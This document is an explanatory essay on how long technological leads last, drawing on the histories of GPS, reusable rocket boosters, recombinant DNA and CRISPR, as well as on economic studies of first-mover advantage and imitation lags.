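The US government at first meant to keep the most accurate GPS signal for its own forces. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course in 1983, it promised civilians the signal free of charge, but the air force added deliberate errors that limited civilian accuracy to about 100 metres. Engineers got round this by building ground stations at precisely known locations, which measured the error in the signal and broadcast a correction. By the late 1990s the US Coast Guard was running such stations for shipping,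 correcting errors that the air force had added. President Clinton had the errors switched off in May 2000.

| System | Full or global service | Deployment lag behind GPS |
|---|---|---|
| GPS (United States) | 1995 | – |
| GLONASS (Russia) | About the end of 1995, then again in 2011 | Under 1 year, or 16 years |
| Galileo (European Union) | 2016, initial services | 21 years |
| BeiDou (China) | 2020 | 25 years |

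Russia's system started only a few years after the American one, but the government stopped paying for replacements in the 1990s, and by 2001 fewer than ten of its satellites were working. Europe and China lagged more because of price. GPS was free, so no later system could undercut it, and the only strong reason to spend billions on another was fear that the United States might one day deny access to the signal. A retired Chinese colonel traced BeiDou's origin to 1996, when he said the army lost the GPS signal while tracking missiles it had fired near Taiwan. His story is hard to check, but the worry behind it was reasonable.

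The United States tried to discourage Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals might overlap with a new American military signal, so that American forces could not jam Galileo without jamming their own signal. Europe went ahead, but in 2004 it agreed to move its signal, and the two sides adopted a common design for civilian signals. The United States could no longer decide who had satellite navigation, and a strong influence over how the next system worked was probably the most it could still get.

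That influence has lasted. The newer systems broadcast civilian signals on or near the main GPS frequency, and one cheap chip can read them all. The United States also keeps an encrypted signal for its forces and can jam the civilian ones over a battlefield. But it can no longer deny navigation to an enemy by withholding GPS. Ordinary phones now use all four systems, and an American shutdown would do most harm to the ships, banks and power grids of the United States and its friends, which use GPS for timing as well as position. The lock-in that Cowan described for reactors did not shut out the later systems, because receiver makers could add a second system without giving up the first.

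### Why nobody followed SpaceX for ten years

A rocket's first stage, or booster, lifts it for the first two or three minutes and then falls away. Until 2015 nearly every orbital booster ended up in the sea or in a desert, which was expensive. The first stage accounts for about 70 per cent of the cost of building Zhuque-3, a rocket made by the Chinese company LandSpace, while its fuel is 1 to 3 per cent of the cost of each launch (Chu 2026, *All 9 recovered engines from China's Zhuque-3 reusable rocket pass acceptance tests*).

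To return, the booster turns round after separation and fires its engines to slow down before it reaches thick air. It steers as it falls, then fires its engines again just above the ground. The fuel this takes reduces the payload the rocket can carry, so reuse saves money only if the rocket flies often.

SpaceX, which Elon Musk founded in 2002, landed a Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and reused one in March 2017. Blue Origin, which Jeff Bezos founded in 2000, landed a New Glenn booster on 13 November 2025 and relaunched it in April 2026 (Ars Technica, *In a surprise launch, China debuts another big rocket designed for reusability*).

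| Developer | First landing of an orbital booster | First reflight |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | December 2015 | March 2017 |
| Blue Origin | November 2025 | April 2026 |
| CASC, China's state rocket maker | July 2026 | None by early December 2026 |
| LandSpace | August 2026 | None by early December 2026 |

Blue Origin reached a looser milestone first when it landed a booster in November 2015, a month before SpaceX. Several news outlets declared that Bezos had won the race. But that rocket, New Shepard, only flies to the edge of space and back. Davis (2015) pointed out that SpaceX's failed attempts up to then had all come on orbital flights, in which the booster also had to lift a second stage and a heavy payload. An orbital booster is also moving much faster when it begins its return.

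SpaceX showed its rocket landings live on the internet, failures included, and any rocket engineer could see roughly what it was doing, so ignorance does not explain why rivals lagged ten years behind. They doubted that reusing rockets would pay. Alain Charmeau, who ran the company that builds Europe's Ariane rockets, said in 2018 that if Europe had ten launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his factory would build one rocket a year and then have nothing to do. That was a reasonable concern for Ariane. French manufacturers may have passed up the spinning jenny for a similar reason.

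Those who did want to follow had to design a new rocket around the landing. A returning booster is nearly empty and therefore light, so it needs an engine that can restart in flight and run at a small fraction of the rocket's full thrust. Falcon 9 can do this by landing on one of its nine modest engines, but a rocket with one or two large engines cannot shut most of them down. Blue Origin began work on its large engine, the BE-4, in 2011, and it first flew in January 2024, on another company's rocket. Money was not the constraint, since Bezos had put more than $10 billion into the firm by 2023, according to CSIS's *How Important Is Blue Origin's Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025).

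CSIS, a Washington think tank, contrasts Blue Origin's measured approach with SpaceX's readiness to fail quickly and learn from it. SpaceX could practise landings on flights its customers had paid for. The Falcon 9 booster tried to land only after finishing its part of the launch, so a crash destroyed only a booster that any other company would have thrown away. Blue Origin did not launch an orbital rocket until January 2025, so it could not practise this way before then.

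### What the lead bought

By November 2025, SpaceX had reflown boosters 500 times and no other company had reflown one, according to ISS Tracker's *The next steps in the quest for full rocket reusability*. By August 2026, SpaceX had reached 614 reflights and had a fleet of 26 boosters, four of which had flown at least 30 times, according to Spaceflight Now's *LandSpace becomes first commercial Chinese company to land an orbital-class booster* (2026).

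There were not enough paying customers for that many launches, as Charmeau had objected. SpaceX solved this by becoming its own biggest customer. In May 2019 it launched the first 60 satellites of Starlink, which provides internet service from low orbit. The satellites are close enough to the ground to respond quickly, but each covers only a small area, so the operator needs thousands of them and has to replace them every few years. That makes little sense for anyone who pays the full price of a new rocket for each launch.

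Starlink passed 11,000 satellites in August 2026 and makes up about two-thirds of all active satellites, according to Space Daily's *On 19 August 2026, SpaceX pushed its Starlink constellation past 11,000 satellites* (2026). It had 13.6 million subscribers at the end of September. SpaceX's connectivity business, which includes Starlink, took in $5.25 billion from July to September, 69 per cent more than a year earlier (Telecompaper, *SpaceX Q3 revenues nearly triple on AI business expansion, Starlink growth*).

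Other companies tried satellite internet from low orbit before SpaceX, and cheap launches probably mattered more than timing. OneWeb launched its first satellites in February 2019, three months before SpaceX's first large batch, and was bankrupt a year later. Both OneWeb and Amazon, which is building its own constellation, needed rockets, and for years SpaceX, their main competitor, was the company best able to supply them. After new owners rescued OneWeb, it lost its Russian launches when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and bought replacements from SpaceX, among others. Amazon signed up that year for twelve launches on New Glenn, a rocket that did not fly until 2025.

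The lead has also given SpaceX a kind of control over the technology's use that Arkwright had only through his patents. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on the Russian fleet. The Outer Space Treaty makes the United States responsible for what its companies do in space, and the American government could have pressured him, but it had no comparable network to offer.

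### The followers in late 2026

Blue Origin's recovery was cut short on 28 May 2026, when a faulty oxygen valve caused a New Glenn to explode on its pad during an engine test. The company cleared the wreckage in nine days and decided to raise the rocket upright with a crane instead of replacing the machine that used to do it (Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026)). It hoped to fly again by the end of the year, but the date has slipped to January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). New Glenn had only one launch pad, so a single accident grounded SpaceX's only American competitor in reuse for at least seven months.

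China's companies are moving faster than Blue Origin did. In December 2025, boosters from two Chinese makers crashed on their first landing attempts. On 10 July 2026, CASC's Long March 10B came back successfully on its maiden flight, which no other rocket had done. Instead of landing legs, it has four hooks that catch on a net stretched over a platform at sea, which saves weight (Billings 2026, *China's long march to reusable rocketry hits another milestone*). On 19 August, LandSpace landed a Zhuque-3 on legs in the Gobi region on its second attempt, though a fire broke out at the base of the booster afterwards. These teams had watched SpaceX land boosters hundreds of times, and the Chinese state wanted them to succeed.

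Landing a booster is easier than reusing it. A recovered booster saves money only if engineers can certify it for another flight without taking it completely apart. LandSpace dismantled all nine of its recovered engines, sent them to its factory and test-fired them, and announced on 20 November that they were fit to fly again. Jiao Yamin, who heads planning at the factory, told Chu that the hardest decision was which parts to open up, and that engineers could make it only with real flight data. CASC had planned to refly its July booster before the end of the year, but no Chinese booster had flown twice by 6 December (Nexithon Technologies' *China Recovered Two Rockets in 40 Days* (2026)). SpaceX took fifteen months to go from its first landing to its first reflight, so China is not late by that standard.

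In the United States, Rocket Lab, Stoke Space, Relativity Space and Firefly are building reusable rockets, and one of them might land a booster in 2027, according to Ars Technica's *The floodgates are open after another Chinese company lands a reusable rocket* (2026). Japan's space agency and the car maker Honda have flown short test hops. SpaceX has added a second, much larger reusable rocket, Starship.

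China wants reusable rockets mainly to launch constellations like Starlink, and it has to hurry to meet the ITU's milestones for the orbits it has claimed. It is already more than nine years behind SpaceX in deploying reused boosters, and the gap will keep growing until Chinese boosters fly again in useful numbers.

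## Genetic engineering and gene editing since 1973

Genetic engineering needs a laboratory bench, some enzymes and a few trained people, whereas a country needs engine factories, test stands and launch pads to launch and land its own rockets. The first developers of genetic engineering therefore had little chance of keeping it to themselves, but for a time they influenced how everyone else used it.

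DNA is a long molecule that stores genetic instructions in a sequence of four chemical letters. A gene is a stretch of that sequence, and most genes contain the instructions for building a protein. Around 1970 biologists learned to cut DNA with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use against viruses. Each restriction enzyme cuts DNA wherever a particular short sequence occurs, and other enzymes can join the pieces. Recombinant DNA is DNA that people have joined from different sources.

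### The pause of 1974 and the Asilomar meeting

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. The plasmid protected bacteria against one antibiotic, and they joined in a piece of DNA that protected against another. They put the new ring into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. Some of the bacteria then survived both drugs and passed the ring on when they divided. In principle, a bacterium could now copy any gene that a biologist spliced into a plasmid. Within a year Cohen, Boyer and John Morrow, a Stanford graduate student, had done the same with frog DNA. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, that experiment suggested that bacteria could become factories for new drugs.

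Biologists were already worried. Morrow's supervisor, Paul Berg, had joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a bacterial virus. He planned to put the result into *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, but dropped the plan after colleagues objected. *A Controversy on Tape*, a history of the debate, wrongly describes his team as having done it. Cohen sent his plasmid to other laboratories only if they promised in writing not to put tumour virus genes into it or pass it on.

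In July 1974 eleven scientists, including Berg, Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. According to *Trust in Science*, one would put antibiotic resistance or toxin genes into self-copying plasmids, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Compliance was voluntary, and Berg later said it was universal.

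The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now opposed the pause, as did the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* reports that both also opposed any declaration by the meeting. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that scientists might have to pay damages if an experiment harmed someone. The next morning, a large majority backed the organisers' draft.

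The draft let most experiments resume, with precautions that matched the estimated risk. Some precautions were physical, such as safety cabinets and sealed rooms, and others were biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, turned these ideas into guidelines with four levels of containment. The lowest level required little more than good laboratory habits, and the highest required airlocks and filtered air. Britain and other countries adopted similar rules.

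### Why a few scientists could set safety practice

Only a few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. Many depended on materials from the people who had signed the letter. The NIH paid for much of the American research and could withdraw its grants from anyone who ignored the guidelines. The precautions were a small burden for most experiments, and nobody lost their lead during the seven-month pause because their rivals were waiting too. Scientists also feared that politicians would write the rules if they did not. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months from the summer of 1976. Congress debated several bills in the following years but passed none.

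The biologists changed their safety practice before any accident, whereas aircraft makers and reactor operators had mostly changed theirs after disasters. The committee that the NIH set up at the biologists' request lasted for decades. In 2016 it reviewed the first American trial of CRISPR-edited cells, according to *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight*. It is much less clear whether the precautions prevented any harm. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, and the feared epidemics did not follow, so the original risk was probably smaller than the scientists had thought.

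The guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, though companies generally said they would follow them. The rules still affected who got ahead. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down in England because the rules on human DNA were strict. Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976, and its partners instead synthesized the gene chemically, a method the rules barely restricted. That September they announced that they had made human insulin in bacteria.

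Critics complain that the Asilomar organisers limited the agenda to laboratory safety. In the early 1970s people had argued mainly about whether anyone should alter human beings. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, which compares the debates in Germany and the United States, describes how attention moved after Asilomar to escaping microbes, regulation and the freedom of research. Shortly before the meeting, Kenneth Quade of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg to ask about the moral and political questions, which the meeting did not take up.

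The Asilomar conference also left out biological weapons, an omission that *The Curious Incident* calls one of the meeting's most significant and least studied aspects. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had campaigned against such weapons, was absent. In those years the Soviet government was starting a large secret programme to apply genetic engineering to germ warfare, although it had signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but a code of laboratory precautions could not have restrained their government, which intended to break the treaty.

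Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the research pause, and Berg and Morrow knew of the plan beforehand. After critics objected, Stanford and Cohen had to justify patenting a technique whose safety was still in doubt. Stanford eventually licensed the patent to any company that paid a modest fee, and several hundred did. The university therefore earned a great deal from the technology without controlling who used it.

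With a broader agenda, the organisers would probably not have reached agreement. Biologists could agree in four days on how to handle bacteria, but not on whether to alter human heredity. That question was still open when a much better tool for doing so became available.

### CRISPR, and a lag of months

CRISPR began as a bacterial defence. Bacteria keep short pieces of DNA from viruses that have attacked them and copy these pieces into RNA. The RNA guides a protein called Cas9 to matching DNA, which Cas9 cuts. In June 2012 Martin Jinek, Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna of the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues showed in *Science* that they could choose where Cas9 cut DNA in a test tube. They also fused the two RNAs that bacteria use into a single guide. Biologists could now aim Cas9 at a new target by changing only about 20 letters of that guide, whereas earlier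 editing tools had needed a new protein for each target.

Editing is possible because the cell repairs the cut. An imprecise repair often disables the gene. If the biologist also supplies DNA with the desired sequence, the cell may copy that sequence into the gap.

Virginijus Šikšnys and his colleagues at Vilnius University in Lithuania independently showed that RNA could direct Cas9 to cut chosen DNA. They sent their paper to the journal *Cell* in April 2012, about two months before the Berkeley team submitted theirs. *Cell* rejected the Vilnius paper without review, and another journal published it that September. The Vilnius team had not made the single-guide RNA, which turned out to be the more convenient tool. The Nobel Committee honoured Doudna and Charpentier in 2020, but not Šikšnys.

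The lags below run from the publication of the Berkeley paper. Eukaryotic cells are cells with a nucleus, including those of plants and animals.

| Milestone | Who | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on cutting chosen DNA | Vilnius | September 2012 | 2 months |
| Editing in eukaryotic cells, as dated by the US patent board | Broad Institute | By 5 October 2012 | 3 months |
| Papers on editing human cells | Broad Institute and Harvard | Early January 2013 | 6 months |
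| Papers on editing human cells | Berkeley and Seoul | Late January 2013 | 7 months |

The Vilnius team submitted its paper on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 before the Berkeley team did, but Berkeley published first. Berkeley then published the tool's use in human cells almost four weeks after two other teams, Feng Zhang's at the Broad Institute, a research centre run with MIT and Harvard, and George Church's at Harvard. The lead in developing the jet engine had similarly passed between Britain and Germany.

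The lags were short because a follower could read the method in a journal and buy the materials cheaply. Several laboratories were already trying to edit genes with older tools, and Zhang had been working on Cas9 before the Berkeley paper came out. Academic teams also shared plasmids through a non-profit repository. Getting a bacterial protein to work inside a human cell took skill, and the Berkeley side's experiments went badly for months. Sherkow (2025), in *A Bare Hope of a Result*, recounts e-mails in which its scientists called the results "disappointing". But laboratories in Massachusetts, California and South Korea already had this tacit knowledge or could acquire it quickly, so it gave no one a lasting lead.

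### The patent dispute

The University of California applied for a patent on 25 May 2012, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. Broad applied later but asked for accelerated examination, and received its first patent in April 2014. Both applications fell under an old US rule that awarded patents to the first to invent, so the dispute depended on laboratory notebooks and on what each side had invented.

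The University of California's early patent claims covered CRISPR in general, and the Broad Institute's covered its use in eukaryotic cells, where most of the money is. In 2018 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that both sets of claims could stand because using CRISPR in eukaryotic cells had not been an obvious next step. In 2019 the patent office's board opened a second case to decide who had first used it in those cells, and in 2022 it chose Broad. In May 2025 the Federal Circuit sent the case back, as the law firm WSGR explains, because the board had focused on the California scientists' doubts and ignored whether routine methods would have been enough to make their idea work.

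On 26 March 2026 the board ruled for Broad again. California relied on a page from Jinek's notebook, dated 1 March 2012, that listed the parts of the system. The board held that the invention was not yet complete, because an ordinary scientist in the field could not have made it work in eukaryotic cells "without extensive research or experimentation" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *PTAB Upholds Priority Win for Broad Institute in CRISPR Patent Case*, 2026). California could point to other laboratories that had succeeded quickly, but the board said these had special expertise in such cells.

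The California side appealed in May 2026, the latest step recorded in Tesfaye's *PTAB Reaffirms Broad's Priority in CRISPR-Cas9 Interference*. WSGR thinks the appeal will be difficult because the court usually defers to the board on facts. Even if Broad wins, it must still face ToolGen of Seoul and the chemical supplier Sigma-Aldrich, whose claims are on hold and who both start with the advantage of an earlier filing date. Patents also apply only where they are granted, and in Europe Broad lost an important one in 2020 because its paperwork had left out an inventor.

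### Who controlled the first treatments

Broad gave Editas Medicine, which Zhang co-founded, the exclusive right to use the disputed patents for human medicines. *In vivo Genome Editing Therapeutic Approaches for Neurological Disorders* describes the need for such licences as a major barrier to entry for new therapies. But the first approved CRISPR therapy, Casgevy, came from the Boston drug company Vertex and from CRISPR Therapeutics, which Charpentier co-founded. Doctors take blood stem cells from a patient with sickle cell disease, edit them to switch a fetal form of haemoglobin back on, and return them after chemotherapy has cleared space in the bone marrow.

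British regulators approved Casgevy in November 2023 and American regulators the next month. Vertex then paid Editas $50 million upfront, with more to follow, for a licence to the patents. Editas gave up its own sickle cell treatment a year later. The patents had so far been upheld in court and brought Editas income, but they did not keep Vertex, the losing side's partner, off the market. The first approval came nearly eleven years after the first papers on editing human cells with CRISPR. The developers spent most of that time proving that the treatment was safe, which they would have had to do whoever owned the patents.

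No single organisation owned the personalised treatment of 2025. Doctors at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia had it custom-made for a boy born in 2024 with a rare and potentially fatal metabolic disorder. It used base editing, a newer method from the Broad Institute that changes one DNA letter without cutting both strands. According to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), the treatment rewrote a single letter in his liver cells. The doctors and their partners, including several manufacturers and a Berkeley institute that Doudna founded, took about six months to design, make and test it, and the American drug regulator, the FDA, allowed them to use it. A hospital could develop such a treatment because the tools were open to academics, though nobody has yet shown how to pay for this at scale.

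### What a licence can forbid

Cohen had attached conditions to his plasmid, and Broad attached some to its patents. The Broad Institute's *Principles for disseminating scientific innovations* lets academic and non-profit researchers use its tools free of charge. Companies need a licence, and their licences exclude human germline editing, meaning changes to embryos, eggs or sperm that later generations would inherit. Agricultural licences exclude three further uses, which Rozen, in *Licensing CRISPR for Agriculture*, explains:

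- *Gene drives*, which spread a gene through a whole wild species within a few generations. They might stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but they could also disrupt ecosystems.
- *Sterile seeds*, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year.
- *Tobacco*, except in research that does not aim at selling it, or for making other products such as medicines in tobacco plants.

Monsanto accepted these terms in 2016 when it took a licence for crops. Broad's terms could at first reach only part of the industry, because DuPont Pioneer, another seed company, held exclusive agricultural rights from the California side and rights from Vilnius University. Broad and DuPont Pioneer then offered their patents as a single licence. Farm companies had lacked a clear route to the full set of patents, according to the Broad Institute's *Removing a major CRISPR licensing roadblock in agriculture*.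 The joint licence kept the bans, so by settling with a rival instead of fighting it, Broad extended its terms to more of the industry.

Such terms work best on companies that need to sell openly in countries where the patents hold, and whose investors ask whether they are free to do so. Seed makers fit that description well. But no company had ever sold sterile seeds, and a United Nations body had recommended a moratorium on them in 2000. Broad's ban on them mostly confirmed a decision the industry had already made, so it is hard to credit the ban with stopping much.

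Broad's licence terms do not bind academics, who need no written licence for their own research. In 2018 scientists at Imperial College London used a CRISPR gene drive to wipe out caged populations of malaria mosquitoes. The terms also have no force in countries where Broad has no patent or against governments that ignore its patents, and they end when the patents expire. A company that Broad refuses can look for a different tool, which *Patents over 'technologies'* describes as one effect of such refusals. Someone working in secret has little reason to ask for a licence.

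### The embryo norm

Editing an embryo changes nearly every cell of the person it becomes, including the cells that will make eggs or sperm. In January 2015 Doudna gathered a small group in Napa, California, including Berg and David Baltimore, who had both helped organise Asilomar. In March they published a paper, signed by Jinek and Church among others, that strongly discouraged anyone from using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In December the American, British and Chinese academies held an international summit in Washington. Its organisers said such use would be irresponsible until scientists had shown it to be safe and society broadly agreed to it.

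The conditions that had helped in 1974 no longer applied. Thousands of laboratories could use CRISPR, and a scientist could fund the work privately. The norm was also vaguer than the Asilomar rules, because nobody had said how to measure broad agreement. In 2017 a committee of the American academies concluded that trials might be acceptable for serious diseases under strict conditions.

In November 2018, just before the second summit opened in Hong Kong, He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. He knew the norm because he had attended a meeting on the subject in Berkeley in 2017. Several American scientists knew of his plans but did not make them public. Scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. He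 says that three healthy children resulted, but nobody has independently evaluated them, according to Zimmer (2026) in The New York Times.

He Jiankui broke the norm, but the response showed how widely other scientists held it. China made implanting edited embryos a crime, and when a Russian biologist said in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent deafness, the Russian government called the plan premature. That year Charpentier and Zhang, but not Doudna, joined a call for a moratorium on births from edited embryos, which governments would decide when to lift. The third summit, in London in 2023, still found that neither the safety evidence nor the public debate was sufficient.

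In the United States, Congress has done more than the inventors of gene editing to restrict the use of edited embryos. Since 2015, a rider in its yearly spending bills has stopped the FDA from considering trials with edited embryos, which makes starting a pregnancy with one effectively illegal.

Low demand also helps to explain why nobody else has announced a birth. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can create several embryos by IVF and choose a healthy one. Editing would matter medically only when every embryo would inherit the disease. Undark cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States fit that description. The method is also unreliable, because CRISPR may edit some of an embryo's cells and not others, and a clinic can test only a few cells without destroying the embryo. The commercial attraction is enhancement. Max Berry, a biotech founder,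 told a 2025 meeting in Berkeley that germline modification was only for enhancement, and that most people in the room wanted smarter babies. The genes that shape intelligence have tiny separate effects, so editing a few of them would probably achieve little.

Several companies have nonetheless challenged the norm since 2025. That summer Cathy Tie, an entrepreneur, told NPR (2025) that she wanted to do the work "in the light, with transparency". Her company, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Bootstrap Bio, which advertised access to genes for height and intelligence, had stopped work in late 2025. Tie has since founded Origin Genomics, which is testing its method on cells in New York. She says it will operate only in the United States. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reports that the company hopes to show that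 the benefits outweigh the risks.

Lucas Harrington, who trained in Doudna's laboratory, started Preventive, a better-connected venture. One of the inventors of prime editing, another precise method from Broad, advises it. Preventive says it aims to find out whether the new tools can safely correct serious diseases. Broad's licences would not let it sell embryo editing done with those tools. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was also considering experiments abroad, possibly in the United Arab Emirates, where the American rider does not apply.

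In June 2026 Dieter Egli's group at Columbia University and its partners reported using base editing to correct disease-related variants in human embryos with relatively high efficiency, but called clinical use premature. Berry thought that, with enough money, someone could implant an edited embryo abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three gene and cell therapy organisations estimated in May 2025 that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Both estimates could be right, since a company can start a pregnancy with an edited embryo long before anyone knows whether the editing is safe.

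## What studies of many technologies found

Jet engines, atomic bombs, Sputnik and CRISPR have detailed histories because they worked and became famous. Historians rarely write about technologies whose inventors went bankrupt in obscurity, or those that a dozen firms copied within a year. This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts what the sample shows. Famous races may make leads look more valuable than they usually are, while famous thefts may make them look shorter. Counting many technologies by one rule helps with both problems, though researchers still have to choose which technologies to count.

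### What became of the pioneers

Research on consumer goods shows how large the bias can be. Before the 1990s, most studies concluded that the first firm in a market kept a large share, about 29 per cent on average. Many of these studies used a database in which companies described their own businesses. The database covered only surviving firms, and 52 per cent of them classed themselves as pioneers. A successful firm can easily believe that it was first if its earliest rivals have vanished.

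Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, instead read what journalists had written while each market was forming. In the 1960s, for example, the magazine Financial World called Howard Johnson's, then the world's biggest chain of highway restaurants, a "pioneer in restaurant franchising", a description that would make a reader today think of McDonald's. Golder and Tellis identified the first firm to sell in 36 of the 50 kinds of product they studied. In 47 per cent of those 36, the pioneer had failed, meaning its original brand was no longer on sale. Pioneers held an average of 10 per cent of their markets in 1990, counting the failures as zero, and still led in only four of the 36. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer had led for five years.

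Golder and Tellis picked their 36 markets in three different ways, and the results depended heavily on which one they used.

| How they picked the markets | Markets | Pioneers that failed | Pioneers' average share | Pioneers still leading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent consumer goods | 17 | 53% | 6% | 6% |
| Goods with a brand that led in 1923 | 12 | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Goods with a famous "pioneer" | 7 | 29% | 21% | 29% |

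Seven markets is a small sample, but the pattern is what selection bias would produce. Even in that group, some of the famous pioneers were not first. 3M sold a copying machine nine years before Xerox did, and an instant camera called the Dubroni went on sale in 1864, long before Polaroid's.

The firms that did well had the largest share when sales began to grow quickly. They had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, and more than half still led. However, the comparison overstates their advantage, because a firm counts as an early leader only if it has already succeeded.

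Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, who have reviewed this research since the 1980s, object to some of the definitions. In *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), they count Xerox as the pioneer of plain-paper copying, which they regard as a separate market. Counting it would raise the number of pioneers still leading from four to five. They also point out that many founders hope to sell to a larger company, so the end of a brand may be a success for the people who started it. Golder and Tellis later extended their work to 66 markets and again found that most pioneers failed, according to an extract from their book on MarketingProfs, a marketing website. Their evidence is strong for frozen dinners and video recorders but weaker for technologies that need government funding.

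### What makes a lead last

Lieberman and Montgomery argue that being first gives a firm only an opportunity, which lasts if at least one of four conditions holds:

- The firm can keep its technology to itself, through patents, secrecy or faster learning.
- It can take something scarce before rivals arrive, such as a good location or a supply of raw material.
- Its customers would lose time or money by switching to a rival.
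- The product becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call a network effect.

Arkwright had legal control over his cotton-spinning technology until he lost his patents. Early satellite operators took scarce positions above the equator, and some of their successors still hold them. The United States and Britain tried to control the supply of uranium, but failed because the Soviet Union could use lower-grade ore.

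Pioneers that gain a lead usually see it shrink. Lieberman and Montgomery cite research on American money market funds, which are easy to imitate. The first fund of a given kind took 29.2 per cent of the market on average, the second 19.2 per cent and the third 5.7 per cent. Other researchers found that pioneers earned higher profits than followers for 12 to 14 years, then lower profits because their costs were higher. Network effects don't reliably protect pioneers either. Among 45 office products and household durables, they shortened pioneers' survival on average, though they could lengthen it for more radical products and larger firms.

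All these figures also mix the effect of entering early with the effect of being a strong company. Samsung was first with successive generations of computer memory chips, earned high profits while it had few competitors, and spent them on being first with the next generation. It could enter early because it was already very good at making chips, so comparing early and late entrants attributes some of the effect of that skill to timing. Huskisson's question about British machinery raises the same problem, and studying more companies doesn't solve it unless some of the weak ones also went first.

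### How fast followers copy

In 1981 the economist Edwin Mansfield, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, published data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. They compared the money and time the innovator had spent, from applied research to the start of manufacturing, with what a legal imitator would need. Imitators needed about 65 per cent of the money and 70 per cent of the time, according to Mansfield in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*.

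Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 per cent or more than 90 per cent of what the innovation had cost. For one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the innovation. In many of those cases, the innovator had tacit knowledge from long, specialised experience that its patents did not reveal.

Patents made less difference than most people expect. Competitors imitated 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years. A patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 per cent, though by about 30 per cent for prescription drugs, whose composition is easy to work out. Firms thought the patent had delayed the first imitator by at least four years for about 15 per cent of the products. Patenting would have made two of the unpatented products easier to copy, because the application would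 have disclosed how they worked.

Followers can also start before a product goes on sale. In 1985 Mansfield reported, from a survey of 100 American firms, that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a firm spends five years on a product, a rival that hears of it after 18 months, starts at once and needs 70 per cent as long will finish at the same time. Few rivals could manage that, since learning that a project exists doesn't show them how to complete it.

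Both surveys rely on what companies reported about themselves, and in the 1981 survey the innovators had to estimate the figures for 14 of the 48 products because no imitator had yet appeared. A later paper, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, uses citation counts to avoid relying on opinions. It puts the most common lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These lags are longer than Mansfield's, probably because a firm can hear about a rival's work well before it builds on it.

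Imitation has also become much faster over the past century. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) measured how long 46 major new products were on sale in the United States before competitors began to enter. The average fell from almost 33 years at the turn of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort attribute most of the change to knowledge and skills moving more easily between firms, and some of it to larger markets.

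This measure counts the time until competitors arrive, whether or not their products are any good. It also leaves out products that nobody wanted to copy. Still, a fall from 33 years to 3.4 is too large for either problem to explain. Followers needed a few months for CRISPR, which is short compared with the recent average, and ten years for reusable boosters, which is very long.

### How technologies spread between countries

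The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and estimated that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. The lags were shorter for newer technologies. Comin and Hobijn inferred adoption dates partly from a mathematical model of how use grows, and many of the countries had little money or no reason to hurry, so 45 years is a poor guide to how long a determined government would take. Their findings do show that most countries can take years or decades to start using a technology after it becomes available, and a single competitor can enter the market long before they do.

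The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a weapon spreads slowly if each unit is expensive, or if adopting it forces an armed service to change its main task or demote its senior people. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, and at first it saw carriers as a source of spotter planes for those ships. The Japanese and American navies used carriers as floating airfields and transformed war at sea.

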